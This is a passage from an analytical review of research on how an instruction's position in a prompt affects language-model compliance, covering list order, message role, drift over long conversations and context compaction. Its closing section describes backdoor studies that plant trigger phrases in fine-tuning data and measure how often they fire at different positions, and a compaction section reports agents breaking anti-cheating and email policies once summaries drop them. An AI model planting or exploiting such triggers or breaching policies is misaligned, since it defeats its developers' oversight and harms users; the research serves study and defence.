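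These curves isolate the effect of position less well than the ones from 2023. Liu and colleagues moved the same passage to different places, whereas Li and colleagues drew different questions from the beginning, middle and end of each report. Some of the apparent effect of position could therefore come from some questions being harder than others.

### Moving a block of worked examples

Prompts often include a few example questions with answers to show the model what to do. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five such examples among four positions: the start or end of the system message, and before or after the question to be answered in the user message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, including multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and summaries.

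On four classification and multiple-choice datasets, putting examples at the start of the system message gave the largest average improvement over a prompt without examples. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gain was about 18 points. Putting the examples after the question usually gave the worst results. In question answering, moving them from the start of the user message to after the question changed more than 30% of the answers without making them more accurate.

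The best position for the examples sometimes reversed between models, which the average does not show. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters improved on 42% of its answers when the examples opened the system message and on 11% when they followed the question. For the 70-billion version, the figures were 21.5% and 88%. Larger models were generally less sensitive to position, but not on every task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user message to the start of the system message changed fewer than 10% of the large Llama's answers and more than 20% of the small one's. On the arithmetic problems, however, almost every model changed more than 90% of its answers.

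Little except the template's markers separates the end of the system message from the start of the user message, so comparing these two placements comes close to testing message role alone. Placing the examples after the question changes much more, because it puts five questions that the model doesn't need to answer between the question it does need to answer and its reply. The poor results from that placement may be due to the examples having too much influence, so they don't necessarily show that late text has little influence.

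Cobbina and Zhou give the largest swing in accuracy as 20 points in one place and 50 in another, so their results for particular tasks are a better guide than either figure. They also count a summary as changed if its overlap with a reference summary shifts by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally good summaries can easily differ by that much, so a change rate near 100% on summaries is weak evidence of instability.

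### Order within a list of constraints

System prompts often contain lists of requirements, such as a maximum sentence length or a set of forbidden words. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, reviews and similar texts, each with 1 to 20 constraints drawn from a pool of 21. They varied the order so that each constraint appeared at many positions in the list, and measured seven models' compliance at each position.

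Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B and two Llama models followed constraints near the top of the list more reliably. Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on those near the bottom. For Claude and Gemini, compliance also peaked sharply at rank 19 and fell abruptly at rank 20.

The study's method of calculating compliance by rank weakens the evidence for primacy. The figure for rank 1 averages over lists of every length, while the figure for rank 20 comes only from lists of 20. Nearly all the models complied less on lists of more than 15 constraints. Suppose a model follows 95% of constraints in lists of up to 15 and 80% in longer lists, regardless of rank. If all list lengths are equally common, its compliance is 91% at rank 1 and 80% at rank 20, which looks like a primacy effect. The recency results are more convincing, because lower compliance on long lists would reduce the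 figures for late ranks. The spike at rank 19 may well be noise. With list lengths evenly spread, only about 200 prompts have a constraint at rank 20 and about 400 have one at rank 19, and some constraints are far harder than others.

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) avoided much of this problem by using lists of fixed lengths. They combined 538 requests with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 instructions in shuffled order and tested five open models. Compliance fell as the lists grew, from 88% to 66% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 56% to 39% in Mixtral 8x7B. They also tested whether instructions in the middle of a list caused the drop, but found no consistent relation between position and compliance across the models. Middle instructions were generally followed no less often than the first or last.

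Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. If each model had a fixed preference for one end of a list, it would be expected to appear clearly in both studies, but it did so in only one. Longer lists and the different mix of constraints could partly explain this. The two results also contradict each other less than they seem to, because if some models favour the top and others the bottom, each model has a bias but there is no consistent relation across models.

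Purpura and colleagues suggest that the recency effect may come from a *mixture-of-experts* architecture, which sends each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. They couldn't check this because Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their models. It also isn't obvious why this architecture would cause a recency effect, since the subnetworks process each token separately and don't replace attention.

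### System message or user message

Moving an instruction within a list does not change its message role. Eliav tested the effect of role more directly by giving a model the same rules in either the system message or the user message. Each prompt asked for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid, and a program checked every rule. The experiment used four formats and 20 essays for each combination of model, number of rules, format and placement, for a total of 960 essays per model.

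The rules came before the essay task in both placements, and the system message was empty when the rules were in the user message. The role therefore changed much more than the order or the distance from the reply. With 160 rules, the differences in compliance were as follows:

| Model | Change when the rules move from system to user message |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
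| Claude Sonnet 5 | no detectable change |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

The effect of placement has opposite signs in the two Qwen models, even though they belong to the same family and are similar in size. A developer therefore can't infer the better placement for one model from results on a closely related one.

The smallest of these effects, 1.8 points, is doubtful. There were only 80 essays per placement for each model at this number of rules, too few to establish a difference that small unless every rule check counts as a separate observation. The checks aren't independent, because an essay that goes wrong early can break many rules together. Gemini's large negative effect of 8.7 points may partly reflect how often, in each placement, it produced a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay, rather than how much weight it gives to each role.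 It often produced these fragments when the rules were in prose or a table.

### One rule in a configuration file

The coding assistant Claude Code reads a configuration file at the start of each session and should follow its conventions throughout. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used such a file to test whether the U-shaped curve for retrieval also holds for a standing rule. The rule required the comment "@tracked" at the start of every function the model wrote or modified. It appeared at one of five positions in a 250-line file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 50 coding sessions with each version.

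| Line of the rule | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

A statistical test found no effect of position, and no sign of a U-shape or a steady decline. Unlike most placement studies, this one also measured how often the behaviour occurred without its cue. In 50 sessions with no configuration file, the comment appeared in none of 524 functions, so the compliance in the table comes from the rule.

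McMillan's conclusion that the design rules out effects of more than about 6 points seems too strong. The first and last positions differed by 5.9 points, with a margin of error of 5.9 points either way, so the true difference could be nearly 12 points. In a simulation based on the study's data, the chance of detecting a 10-point effect of position was 99%, which makes a large effect unlikely, but a preference of several points for the top of the file remains possible.

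The test also covers a narrow range of positions. Claude Code loads the whole file at the start of the session, before the code and tool results, so even line 250 is near the beginning of what the model has read by the time it writes its last function. The result is weak evidence about rules that arrive much later, and compliance over a long session is a separate question.

### How placement compares with other influences

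An instruction's placement can have a real effect that is still small compared with other influences. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied *process instructions*, which tell a model how to do a task as well as what to produce. In the basic test, the model had to open 50 files one at a time, even though it had a tool that could process them all in one batch.

In 192 sessions, Shin put the instruction in the system message, the user message or the description of a tool, or repeated it. Compliance was lowest (26%) when the instruction was in the tool description and highest (65%) when it was repeated. Repetition adds text as well as changing its position, so the difference isn't due to placement alone.

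Shin reports that placement explained 8.9% of the variance in compliance, while the content of the instruction explained 35.8%, about four times as much. The figure for content comes from another experiment, in which six models received four wordings in 240 sessions. No model complied with the plainest wording. Wordings that added urgency, claimed authority or forbade batch reading raised average compliance to between 60% and 75%. The share of variance that a factor explains depends on which options the experimenter compares. Content would have explained much less if the four wordings had been near-synonyms, as would placement if four similar positions had been tested. The fourfold ratio therefore applies to the options tested in these experiments and may not hold for others.

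Other studies also contain changes that mattered more than placement:

| Study | Effect of placement | Effect of another change |
|---|---|---|
| McMillan | 62% to 68% compliance across five positions | 45% to 84% across five coding tasks |
| Eliav | 9 points or less with 160 rules | perfect essays fell from 59–94% with 10 rules to 2% or less with 80 |
| Shin | 26% to 65% across four placements | 0% to 75% after removal of the batch tool |
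| Purpura and colleagues | opposite trends in different models | 7% to 99% compliance across models with a request for lists made with dashes |

The columns use different measures, so they can be compared only by order of magnitude. Still, if a test of position also changes the coding task or the wording, even slightly, that change could easily make a larger difference than the placement.

### What could reconcile the results

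Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. In a retrieval test, the question tells the model what to look for, and the hard part is picking the right passage out of many similar ones. When several passages match almost equally well, a small positional advantage can decide which one the model picks. When only one passage matches, as with Eliav's invented names, the model can find it at any position. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with unique identifiers in the middle of a list. Uniqueness helps only if the model is also good enough at matching.

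A standing rule such as McMillan's is different because no question in the prompt refers back to it when the model begins a function. Once the model has marked one function with a comment, that more recent comment may cue it to mark the next, and the position of the original rule would then matter less. None of these studies tested this by removing the earlier comments.

The user's request to "answer in German whenever I say cobalt" is a standing rule of this kind, but it also requires the model to notice the code word. If training has put the rule into the weights, the code word still has to take effect without a later question that names it, so the retrieval curve is a poor guide to where in a prompt a trained trigger will work.

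Li and colleagues directly tested the effect of distance from the instructions. In their sentence task, the instructions normally came at the end of the report, far from any blank near the beginning. They moved the instructions to just after the report's opening section, or to the middle, and left the blanks and candidate sentences unchanged. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instructions and fell for those further away.

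For this task, there is fairly good evidence that closeness between an instruction and the text it applies to matters, whichever end of the prompt they are at. Moving the instructions also changes their order relative to the blanks, but order alone doesn't explain the result. When the instructions come early, the model can use them while it processes everything that follows. If that were the main benefit, accuracy should have risen at all the later blanks, but it fell at the distant ones.

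When rules conflict, a model may favour the one that came last or the one in the system message. Elder and colleagues measured a milder conflict, between instructions that are hard for a model to satisfy together. They gave Llama 3.3 70B every pair of instructions from a list and scored conflict by how often it failed at least one of the two. Prompts with more conflict had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.79 for two instructions and −0.37 for ten. Conflict therefore partly explains why long lists fail, independently of position, but the evidence is correlational, and difficult instructions would raise the conflict score even if they didn't interfere with each other.

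McMillan added a second file that directly contradicted the rule, telling the model never to put comments of this kind inside functions. Compliance with the original rule was 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it, and McMillan found no sign that the contradiction's effect depended on whether the rule was in the middle or at the bottom of its file. The model may have treated the required comment as an exception to a general preference for clean code, in which case the two rules never competed. A stricter test would use two rules that allow no such exception, such as "always reply in German" and "always reply in English", and swap their order within the same message.

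## How early instructions fare as a conversation grows

Chatbots often follow an instruction early in a conversation but later stop following it, which researchers call *instruction drift*. The instruction stays the same distance from the start of the conversation, but each turn adds text between it and the next reply.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift from the system message in LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system message, such as "Always reply in French," talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the latest message to it with a set question and scored the answer with a program. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2 gradually stopped following its own system message. It also began to follow the other copy's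 system message, which it could only infer from what that copy wrote.

As a conversation grows, several changes could make the model less likely to follow an early instruction. The instruction is further from the reply, which matters if the model gives more weight to nearby text. The added text takes a share of the attention wherever it appears, as the dilution formula describes. The context also includes the model's own earlier replies, whose patterns it may continue, and newer user requests, some of which may conflict with the instruction. Distance, dilution, imitation and conflict usually increase together, so researchers can't separate their effects using a falling compliance curve alone.

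### How far compliance falls

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 50-turn conversations with 11 models, using instructions written by real users, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They kept only instructions that models usually violate when not given them, so a model couldn't score well by accident. With a single instruction in the first message, average compliance fell by 26% between the first reply and the fiftieth. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best-performing model, lost no more than 12%.

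Compliance fell by 38% when the first message contained three instructions, and by 63% when the user added the second and third later. The 63% figure overstates how much compliance faded, because a reply had to satisfy every instruction in force to count as a success, which meant one instruction at the start and three at the end. A model that follows each of three instructions 80% of the time, independently, satisfies all three in 51% of its replies.

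In another version, the user replaced the instruction every ten turns. Compliance returned to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. If conversation length alone weakened instructions, the later ones would have started out weaker, so an instruction's age seems to matter more than the conversation's length. After each replacement, compliance fell faster than it had after the first message, possibly because the model was imitating the ten or more replies in its context written under older instructions.

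These figures may overstate how often models ignore early instructions, because the software dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. A model that no longer received an instruction got the same score as one that ignored it.

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026) ended each conversation when a simulated user ran out of patience, rather than after a fixed number of turns. GPT-5 did best, with a stability score of 66.4%, 5.59% ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The gaps between models widened as conversations went on, so a short test would have missed much of that difference.

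### Prohibitions and positive requirements

Some kinds of instruction may fade faster than others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared prohibitions with requirements in 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model worked as an assistant debugging a web application. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required it to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with a fixed tag, and include an incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

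The user then kept asking the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a full report on the incident, and a program checked that report against all eight rules. In half of the trials, the model also had descriptions of 20 extra cloud tools in its context, which added about 10,000 tokens. Most combinations of model, turn and condition had 30 trials.

Gamage's main result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements held at 100%. The fall describes one prohibition, the ban on bullet points, in one model, Mistral Large 3, without the extra tools. The full results for that model are less dramatic:

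| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with the tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Average compliance with the five prohibitions fell from 95% to 80% and then to 71%. Mistral shows an asymmetry, but most of it comes from two layout rules.

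Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only three other models. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule at every depth. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left out the required closing tag in more than half of the trials at every depth. Nemotron's compliance with the three requirements rose from 37–57% at turn 5 to 87–100% at turn 25.

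Gamage reports that prohibitions failed significantly more often than requirements in both Qwen and Nemotron, but averaging the published rates rule by rule gives the opposite order. Without the extra tools, Qwen broke the average requirement in 21% of trials and the average prohibition in 15%, while Nemotron broke them in 16% and 9%. Requirements also failed more often with the extra tools. Mistral is therefore the only model that clearly shows a general asymmetry.

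The proposed mechanism is still plausible. When a model obeys a requirement, such as including "STATUS:", each reply becomes an example for the next, so compliance reinforces itself. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves nothing distinctive to copy, so the model has to keep relying on the original rule. Nemotron's rising compliance is consistent with self-reinforcement. Qwen's closing tag is a counterexample, because compliance stayed between 23% and 47% even though the tag appeared in many of the model's replies.

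Imitation could also explain why models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows. A model that writes a bulleted list at turn 8 may copy that format at turn 16, so a few early slips could lead to more even if the model used the rule just as well as before. Gamage favours attention dilution as the main cause but acknowledges that the design can't separate the two explanations. A test with an artificial history of perfect replies could separate them.

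A preregistered replication on DeepSeek V4 Pro did not support the asymmetry between prohibitions and requirements. It tested two prohibitions in 9,000 sessions, with 150 for each combination of conditions, and a requirement in another 1,800. At depth 10, the model complied with the prohibitions in 39% of sessions and with the requirement in none, a gap of −39 points. The replication compares this with a gap of +67 points in Mistral, but that figure matches Mistral's results at turn 16. Mistral's gap at turn 10 was +47 points, so the direction reverses with either figure.

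The two designs differ enough that both results could be right. The replication measured one model far more precisely and used different rules, some written as capitalised verbs in brackets, such as RESOLVE and AWAIT. It also padded the conversations with imported text. That text repeated some of the rules' vocabulary, so it acted as an accidental reminder that grew with depth. The 0% result shows that requirements don't always persist, but it is weaker evidence against self-reinforcement, because a model that never produces the required pattern has no examples of its own to copy.

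### Imitation of earlier replies

In a live conversation, whether the earlier replies follow an instruction depends on the model, so Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, supplied those replies themselves. In their benchmark, VerIFY, the first user message contains an instruction such as "Respond in three sentences", and unrelated questions and answers then extend the conversation to 10, 25 or 50 turns. The earlier replies all follow the instruction in one version, all break it in another, and are unaltered in a third.

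Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B all complied with an instruction most often when earlier replies in the conversation had complied. Earlier replies that broke the instruction sharply reduced compliance. Whether earlier replies complied had a larger effect than whether the instruction appeared only in the first message or in every message. The two smaller models complied at a high rate after compliant replies even when the conversation never contained the instruction. A tester who looked only at the last reply would wrongly attribute this compliance to an instruction.

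Imitation doesn't explain everything. In a further test, all the earlier replies followed the instruction except for one slip five turns before the final question, and the model itself wrote the replies after the slip. Gemma 2 27B complied with 74% of final questions in 10-turn conversations, 34% in 25-turn ones and 32% in 50-turn ones, even though the longer conversations contained many more compliant replies to imitate and the slip was equally recent in all of them. The model was apparently less likely to recover from the slip when the instruction was further back. Gemma 7B showed no such decline, at 55%, 58% and 58%.

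In the same test, Gemma 2's compliance with style instructions, all of them positive requirements, fell from 84% at 10 turns to 1.5% at 50. Its compliance with security and alignment instructions, nearly all of them prohibitions, fell only from 65% to 58%. This is the reverse of Gamage's result for Mistral.

Accidental compliance probably explains part of the reversal. If a rule against saying "green" no longer affects a model, the model will still comply when the question is about gene therapy. It will usually break "Respond in three sentences" once that instruction stops having an effect. But many models use bullet points in technical reports by default, so any weakening of a ban on them shows quickly. The difference may depend on how strongly a rule opposes the model's habits, rather than on whether its wording is positive or negative. Gamage's trials can't settle this because they all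 included the policy file, so there is no rate of compliance without it.

### Attention to the system message

If distance or dilution weakens an early instruction, the model's attention to it should fall as the conversation grows. In 2024, Li and colleagues measured this in LLaMA2-7B. The share of attention on the system message stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Uniform dilution would instead produce a smooth decline that continued during each reply. The drops came when the other speaker's text was added, so the source of the added text seems to matter as well as the amount. Li and colleagues describe the drops as co-occurring with drift from the instructions, and their published curves come from one attention head.

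Gamage's experiment with extra tool descriptions also suggests that the amount of added text isn't decisive. When Gamage replaced the cloud tools with slightly longer neutral padding, the padding reproduced 38% of the tools' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Chat templates usually put tool descriptions at the start of the sequence. If they did so here, the extra tools came before the policy file, and adding them tested dilution and distraction without changing the distance between the rules and the reply.

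Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Closes*, give the most detailed account of how attention to early instructions changes. They define a *goal accessibility ratio*, the average share of attention that the tokens of a reply give to the tokens that state the task in the system message:

$$\text{GAR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|R_\tau|}\sum_{\ell,h}\;\sum_{i \in R_\tau}\;\sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

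Here $R_\tau$ is the set of tokens in the reply at turn $\tau$, $G$ is the set of task tokens, and $a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Dividing by the number of layers $L$, heads $H$ and reply tokens keeps the ratio between 0 and 1.

Over 50 turns of ordinary conversation, the ratio fell by 27% to 48% in the four main models, mostly in the first ten turns. This loss of attention to the instructions hardly changed behaviour on two tasks. In the first, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral still recalled all five facts from their system messages at turn 50, although Qwen 2.5 7B recalled only 77%. In the second, the system message set five rules for the style of every answer. Mistral broke 35% of them over the whole conversation and 38% over the last 16 turns, while Llama broke 50% and 49%.

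To find out what happens when the attention disappears completely, Dongre and colleagues masked everything more than 4,096 tokens back, which hid the task tokens from somewhere between turns 19 and 23 onward. By turn 50, recall of the five facts had fallen to 45% in Mistral, 19% in Mixtral, 6% in Qwen and zero in Llama. The effect on other tasks varied. Mistral's compliance with a set of customer-service policies fell from 61% to 6%, while Llama's fell only from 80% to 78%.

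This is causal evidence that the mask damages recall, but the mask differs from natural fading because attention in the unmasked conversations never came close to zero. The mask also hides the first token, which in many models is an attention sink, so it could harm a model in ways unrelated to the instruction. Dongre and colleagues accept that Llama and Qwen were never trained with such a mask, and base their causal interpretation mainly on Mistral, which they describe as trained with a sliding window. However, they list the version of Mistral they used as having full attention.

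Some models still recalled facts after the mask had blocked access to the system message. Dongre and colleagues suggest that the network's internal vectors had preserved some of the information. A simple classifier could use the vector just before a reply to predict whether recall would succeed. It ranked a successful conversation above a failed one between 87% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. This is a correlation, and an attempt to show causation failed. The researchers copied vectors from a successful conversation into a failed one in 30 pairs of Mistral conversations. Copying from a conversation with the right facts helped no more than copying from one with the wrong facts. More simply, the model could have taken some of the information from its earlier answers to questions about the facts, some of which were still inside the 4,096-token window.

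### Newer requests

A model may also have full access to an instruction but prioritise something newer. Dongre and colleagues tested this by having the user press the model to break its style rules, gently at first and explicitly by the end. From turn 16 onwards, without the mask, Qwen's violation rate was 58% under pressure and 48% without it. Llama's rose from 52% to 56%, and Mistral's stayed at 35%. Even in Qwen, the difference almost disappeared over the last 16 turns, when the pressure was strongest. Conflict therefore doesn't reliably explain drift across models, at least with this kind of pressure.

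Asking the model to repeat its instructions can show whether it has lost access to them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes models that repeat a constraint on request but still violate it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes the same distinction, using a benchmark that tests whether a model under ordinary social pressure from a user still follows the constraints it remembers. In the DeepSeek replication, the model remembered the rule about bracketed verbs every time it broke it, whereas in the control condition it broke the rule only when it did not know it. The same model can therefore drift either by forgetting an instruction or by failing to follow one it remembers.

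A model is sometimes right to follow a newer request over an earlier one. If a user asks for short answers and later asks for a long explanation, most people would want the long explanation. A benchmark that scores only the first instruction would count the long explanation as drift.

### When software removes the instruction

In long agent sessions, an early instruction may no longer be in the context window. Many coding agents use *compaction*, in which a model summarises the work so far when the window is nearly full, and the agent continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction in long programming tasks with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One task came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three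 rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing.

The loss often didn't show in the agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well whether compaction happened early or late, because their work was saved in files they could reread. The rules, however, existed only in the conversation. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A user could easily mistake this loss for the fading of prohibitions that Gamage describes, although the cause is different.

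In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) shows that such omissions change behaviour. Seven models received a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would violate it. No model violated the policy while it was still in the context window. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, compared with 47% when the models had never received a policy. For 81 of the summaries, three other models judged whether the policy had survived. The violation rate was 40% when it hadn't survived and zero when it had.

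In experiments with GLM-5.1, Chen also separated the effect of omitting a policy from the effect of conversation length. The model never violated the policy when it was visible in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. It violated the policy in 60% of trials when the conversation was summarised without it, and never when Chen put the policy back into the same summary. The conversation was short by current standards, so this doesn't rule out early instructions losing influence over much longer ones. The summaries had a tight word limit, and violations were less common when Chen loosened it.

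In Chen's setup, policies in the system message lost none of their effect because compaction preserved that message. The same policies became 50 points less effective when given as user instructions and 33 points less effective when placed in tool results. Norms that models had learned in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, also survived compaction much better than company-specific rules.

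### What reminders achieve

Robinette and colleagues compared the obvious remedy, repeating the instruction, with several others. They used the conversations with a single slip and applied each remedy whenever a reply broke the instruction. The table gives compliance on the final question after 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Remedy | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74%, 34%, 32% | 55%, 58%, 58% |
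| Repeat the instruction in the next message | 79%, 78%, 76% | 65%, 64%, 61% |
| Rewrite the bad reply so that it complies | 76%, 41%, 40% | 66%, 63%, 61% |
| Summarise the conversation and restate the instruction | 79%, 80%, 79% | 63%, 61%, 59% |
| Give the instruction a fixed 60% weight in attention | 84%, 85%, 81% | 41%, 43%, 39% |

In Gemma 2, a reminder almost removed the effect of conversation length. Rewriting the bad reply helped much less, even though it left the model with an apparently clean record to imitate. Distance or dilution must therefore have caused much of the effect in this model. The result with a fixed attention weight also supports this, since the fixed weight protects the instruction from dilution without moving it. However, the fixed weight made Gemma 7B worse, partly because the model often declined to answer. Summarising worked well here because the method always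 restated the instruction afterwards, which ordinary compaction doesn't guarantee.

Reminders can reduce compliance when they quote what they forbid. One remedy combined an explanation of the mistake, a corrected reply and the instruction. In 10-turn conversations with Gemma 7B, it lowered compliance with security and alignment rules from 61% to 44%. Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to repeated exposure to the forbidden words.

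Reinserting the policy after compaction can be enough to stop violations. Chen added it back after every summary, using about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero in all seven models. For instructions that fade within an intact conversation, Gamage recommends a reminder at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, but reports no trial of this. Seven turns also looks too long for some uses of Qwen, which already broke the ban on bullet points in 90% of trials at turn 5 when the extra tools were present.

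Dongre and colleagues tested reminders under their mask by repeating the facts from the system message in user messages to Mistral at regular intervals and measuring recall four to nine turns later. The reminders were still well inside the window, but they didn't improve recall or attract renewed attention. The way the mask disrupts the model may explain this, and the result doesn't contradict the gains in unmasked conversations.

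A model fine-tuned to respond to a cue may not keep responding if the cue appears only once, early in the conversation. *DIAL* (2026) tested a model trained to give its replies a certain quality when a line in the context names that quality. When the line appeared only in the first turn of a ten-turn conversation, the replies lost the quality from the second turn on, even after the model was trained on longer conversations. The method normally puts the line at the start of every reply, so the model may have learned to respond to it only there. Distance and dilution are less likely explanations, because one extra turn adds little of either.

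## What happens when a trained trigger is moved

Many trained triggers, like the cue in *DIAL*, have a usual place in the prompt. The developer chooses this place and puts the trigger there in every training example and when testing the finished model. Such tests don't measure how the model responds to the trigger elsewhere, and the training examples usually don't determine this either.

### Rules that fit the same examples

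Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 conversations. Half of them open with "cobalt" and have German replies, and the other half lack the word and have English replies. One possible rule, $F_{\text{any}}$, is to reply in German if "cobalt" appears anywhere. Another, $F_{\text{start}}$, is to reply in German only if "cobalt" is the first word. Fine-tuning lowers the *loss* $L$, which measures how badly the model predicts the training replies, and both rules give the same reply to every training input $x_n$:

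$$F_{\text{any}}(x_n) = F_{\text{start}}(x_n) \text{ for every } n \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(F_{\text{any}}) = L(F_{\text{start}})$$

The loss doesn't favour either rule, and a million more conversations of the same kind wouldn't change that, a problem philosophers of science call *underdetermination*. Many other rules fit the data equally well, such as "within the first ten words", "before the user's request" or "in the first user message". The model could also learn no clean rule and instead respond strongly to "cobalt" at the start and weakly elsewhere.

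The model therefore learns whichever response its architecture and earlier training make easiest, which is hard to predict. A model with rotary encoding works with relative distances, so it may need no extra mechanism to recognise "cobalt" anywhere. But Chowdhury's measurements suggest that trained models are also sensitive to where a new piece of text begins, so "a message that opens with cobalt" may be just as easy to recognise.

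A developer can distinguish $F_{\text{start}}$ from $F_{\text{any}}$ with examples that place the trigger after the start of the prompt. German replies to those examples rule out $F_{\text{start}}$, and English replies rule out $F_{\text{any}}$. Near misses that differ from the trigger only in wording can't distinguish the two. One design from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has this limitation, because the trigger "Deployment mode:" and five similar phrases each open 12.5% of the training prompts.

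### A grid of training and test positions

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller provide the most direct evidence in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added a trigger phrase, "tell me seriously", to 181 of the positive training reviews (5%) and left the labels correct. The fire rate is the share of negative reviews containing the phrase that the model classified as positive.

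One study trained four versions of a model, with the trigger phrase at the end of the review, at the start, at a random place, or after the tenth word. Each version was then tested with the phrase in each of the four positions. The training reviews came from SST2, a collection of single sentences about films. The tests used SST2 and three other collections.

| Test reviews | Place in training | Tested at end | Tested at start | Tested at random | Tested after 10th word |
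|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | End | 99% | 68% | 35% | 42% |
| SST2 | Start | 92% | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| SST2 | Random | 70% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| SST2 | After 10th word | 97% | 96% | 83% | 85% |
| IMDB | End | 73% | 26% | 14% | 14% |
| IMDB | Start | 40% | 67% | 15% | 16% |
| IMDB | Random | 29% | 29% | 17% | 18% |
| IMDB | After 10th word | 60% | 62% | 32% | 41% |
| Yelp | End | 85% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
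| Yelp | Start | 37% | 60% | 12% | 12% |
| Yelp | Random | 25% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Yelp | After 10th word | 73% | 65% | 34% | 38% |
| Amazon | End | 77% | 37% | 11% | 9% |
| Amazon | Start | 30% | 83% | 13% | 11% |
| Amazon | Random | 23% | 31% | 16% | 16% |
| Amazon | After 10th word | 57% | 74% | 33% | 34% |

A model fine-tuned without the trigger phrase labelled 3% to 10% of the negative reviews as positive, so a trigger with no effect would appear to work about that often.

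The version trained with the phrase at the end learned something between "the phrase anywhere" and "the phrase at the end". In its first row, the figures for the other three positions are 68%, 35% and 42%. They would be about 99% under the first rule and near 10% under the second. On the other collections, the same version came much closer to the second rule.

For the version trained with the phrase at the start, moving it ten words later lowered the fire rate from 93% to 47% on SST2 and from 83% to 11% on Amazon reviews. Moving it to the end lowered the rates less, to 92% and 30%. Distance from the trained position therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but whether the phrase stands at an edge of the text seems to. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the phrase reads as a non sequitur when it interrupts a sentence. A tester who tried only the start and end of SST2 reviews would have concluded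 that this trigger hardly depends on position.

Random placement in training prevents the model from learning a rule tied to one position, so the trigger should work equally well everywhere. On SST2 it nearly did, with rates between 64% and 70%, but it was weaker overall. Training with the phrase after the tenth word gave higher rates than random placement in all 16 comparisons. The model trained this way even responded more often when the phrase was at the edges than when it was in its trained position. Perhaps a model that learns to detect a phrase in the middle of a sentence can easily detect it at an edge, while the reverse is harder. A fire rate therefore depends on both how hard the position is and how well it matches the training data, and a test at a single position can't separate the two.

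These numbers may not carry over to chat models, because the task was classification, the inputs were reviews rather than conversations, and there was only one trigger phrase. The labels were also correct, so the model could do well in training while ignoring the phrase, which may be why scattering the phrase over many places weakened its effect so much. The grid has one figure per cell and no measure of variation between training runs, so the difference between 92% and 93% can't be distinguished from noise. Raghuram and colleagues do report similar trends in a version of the model with 780 million parameters.

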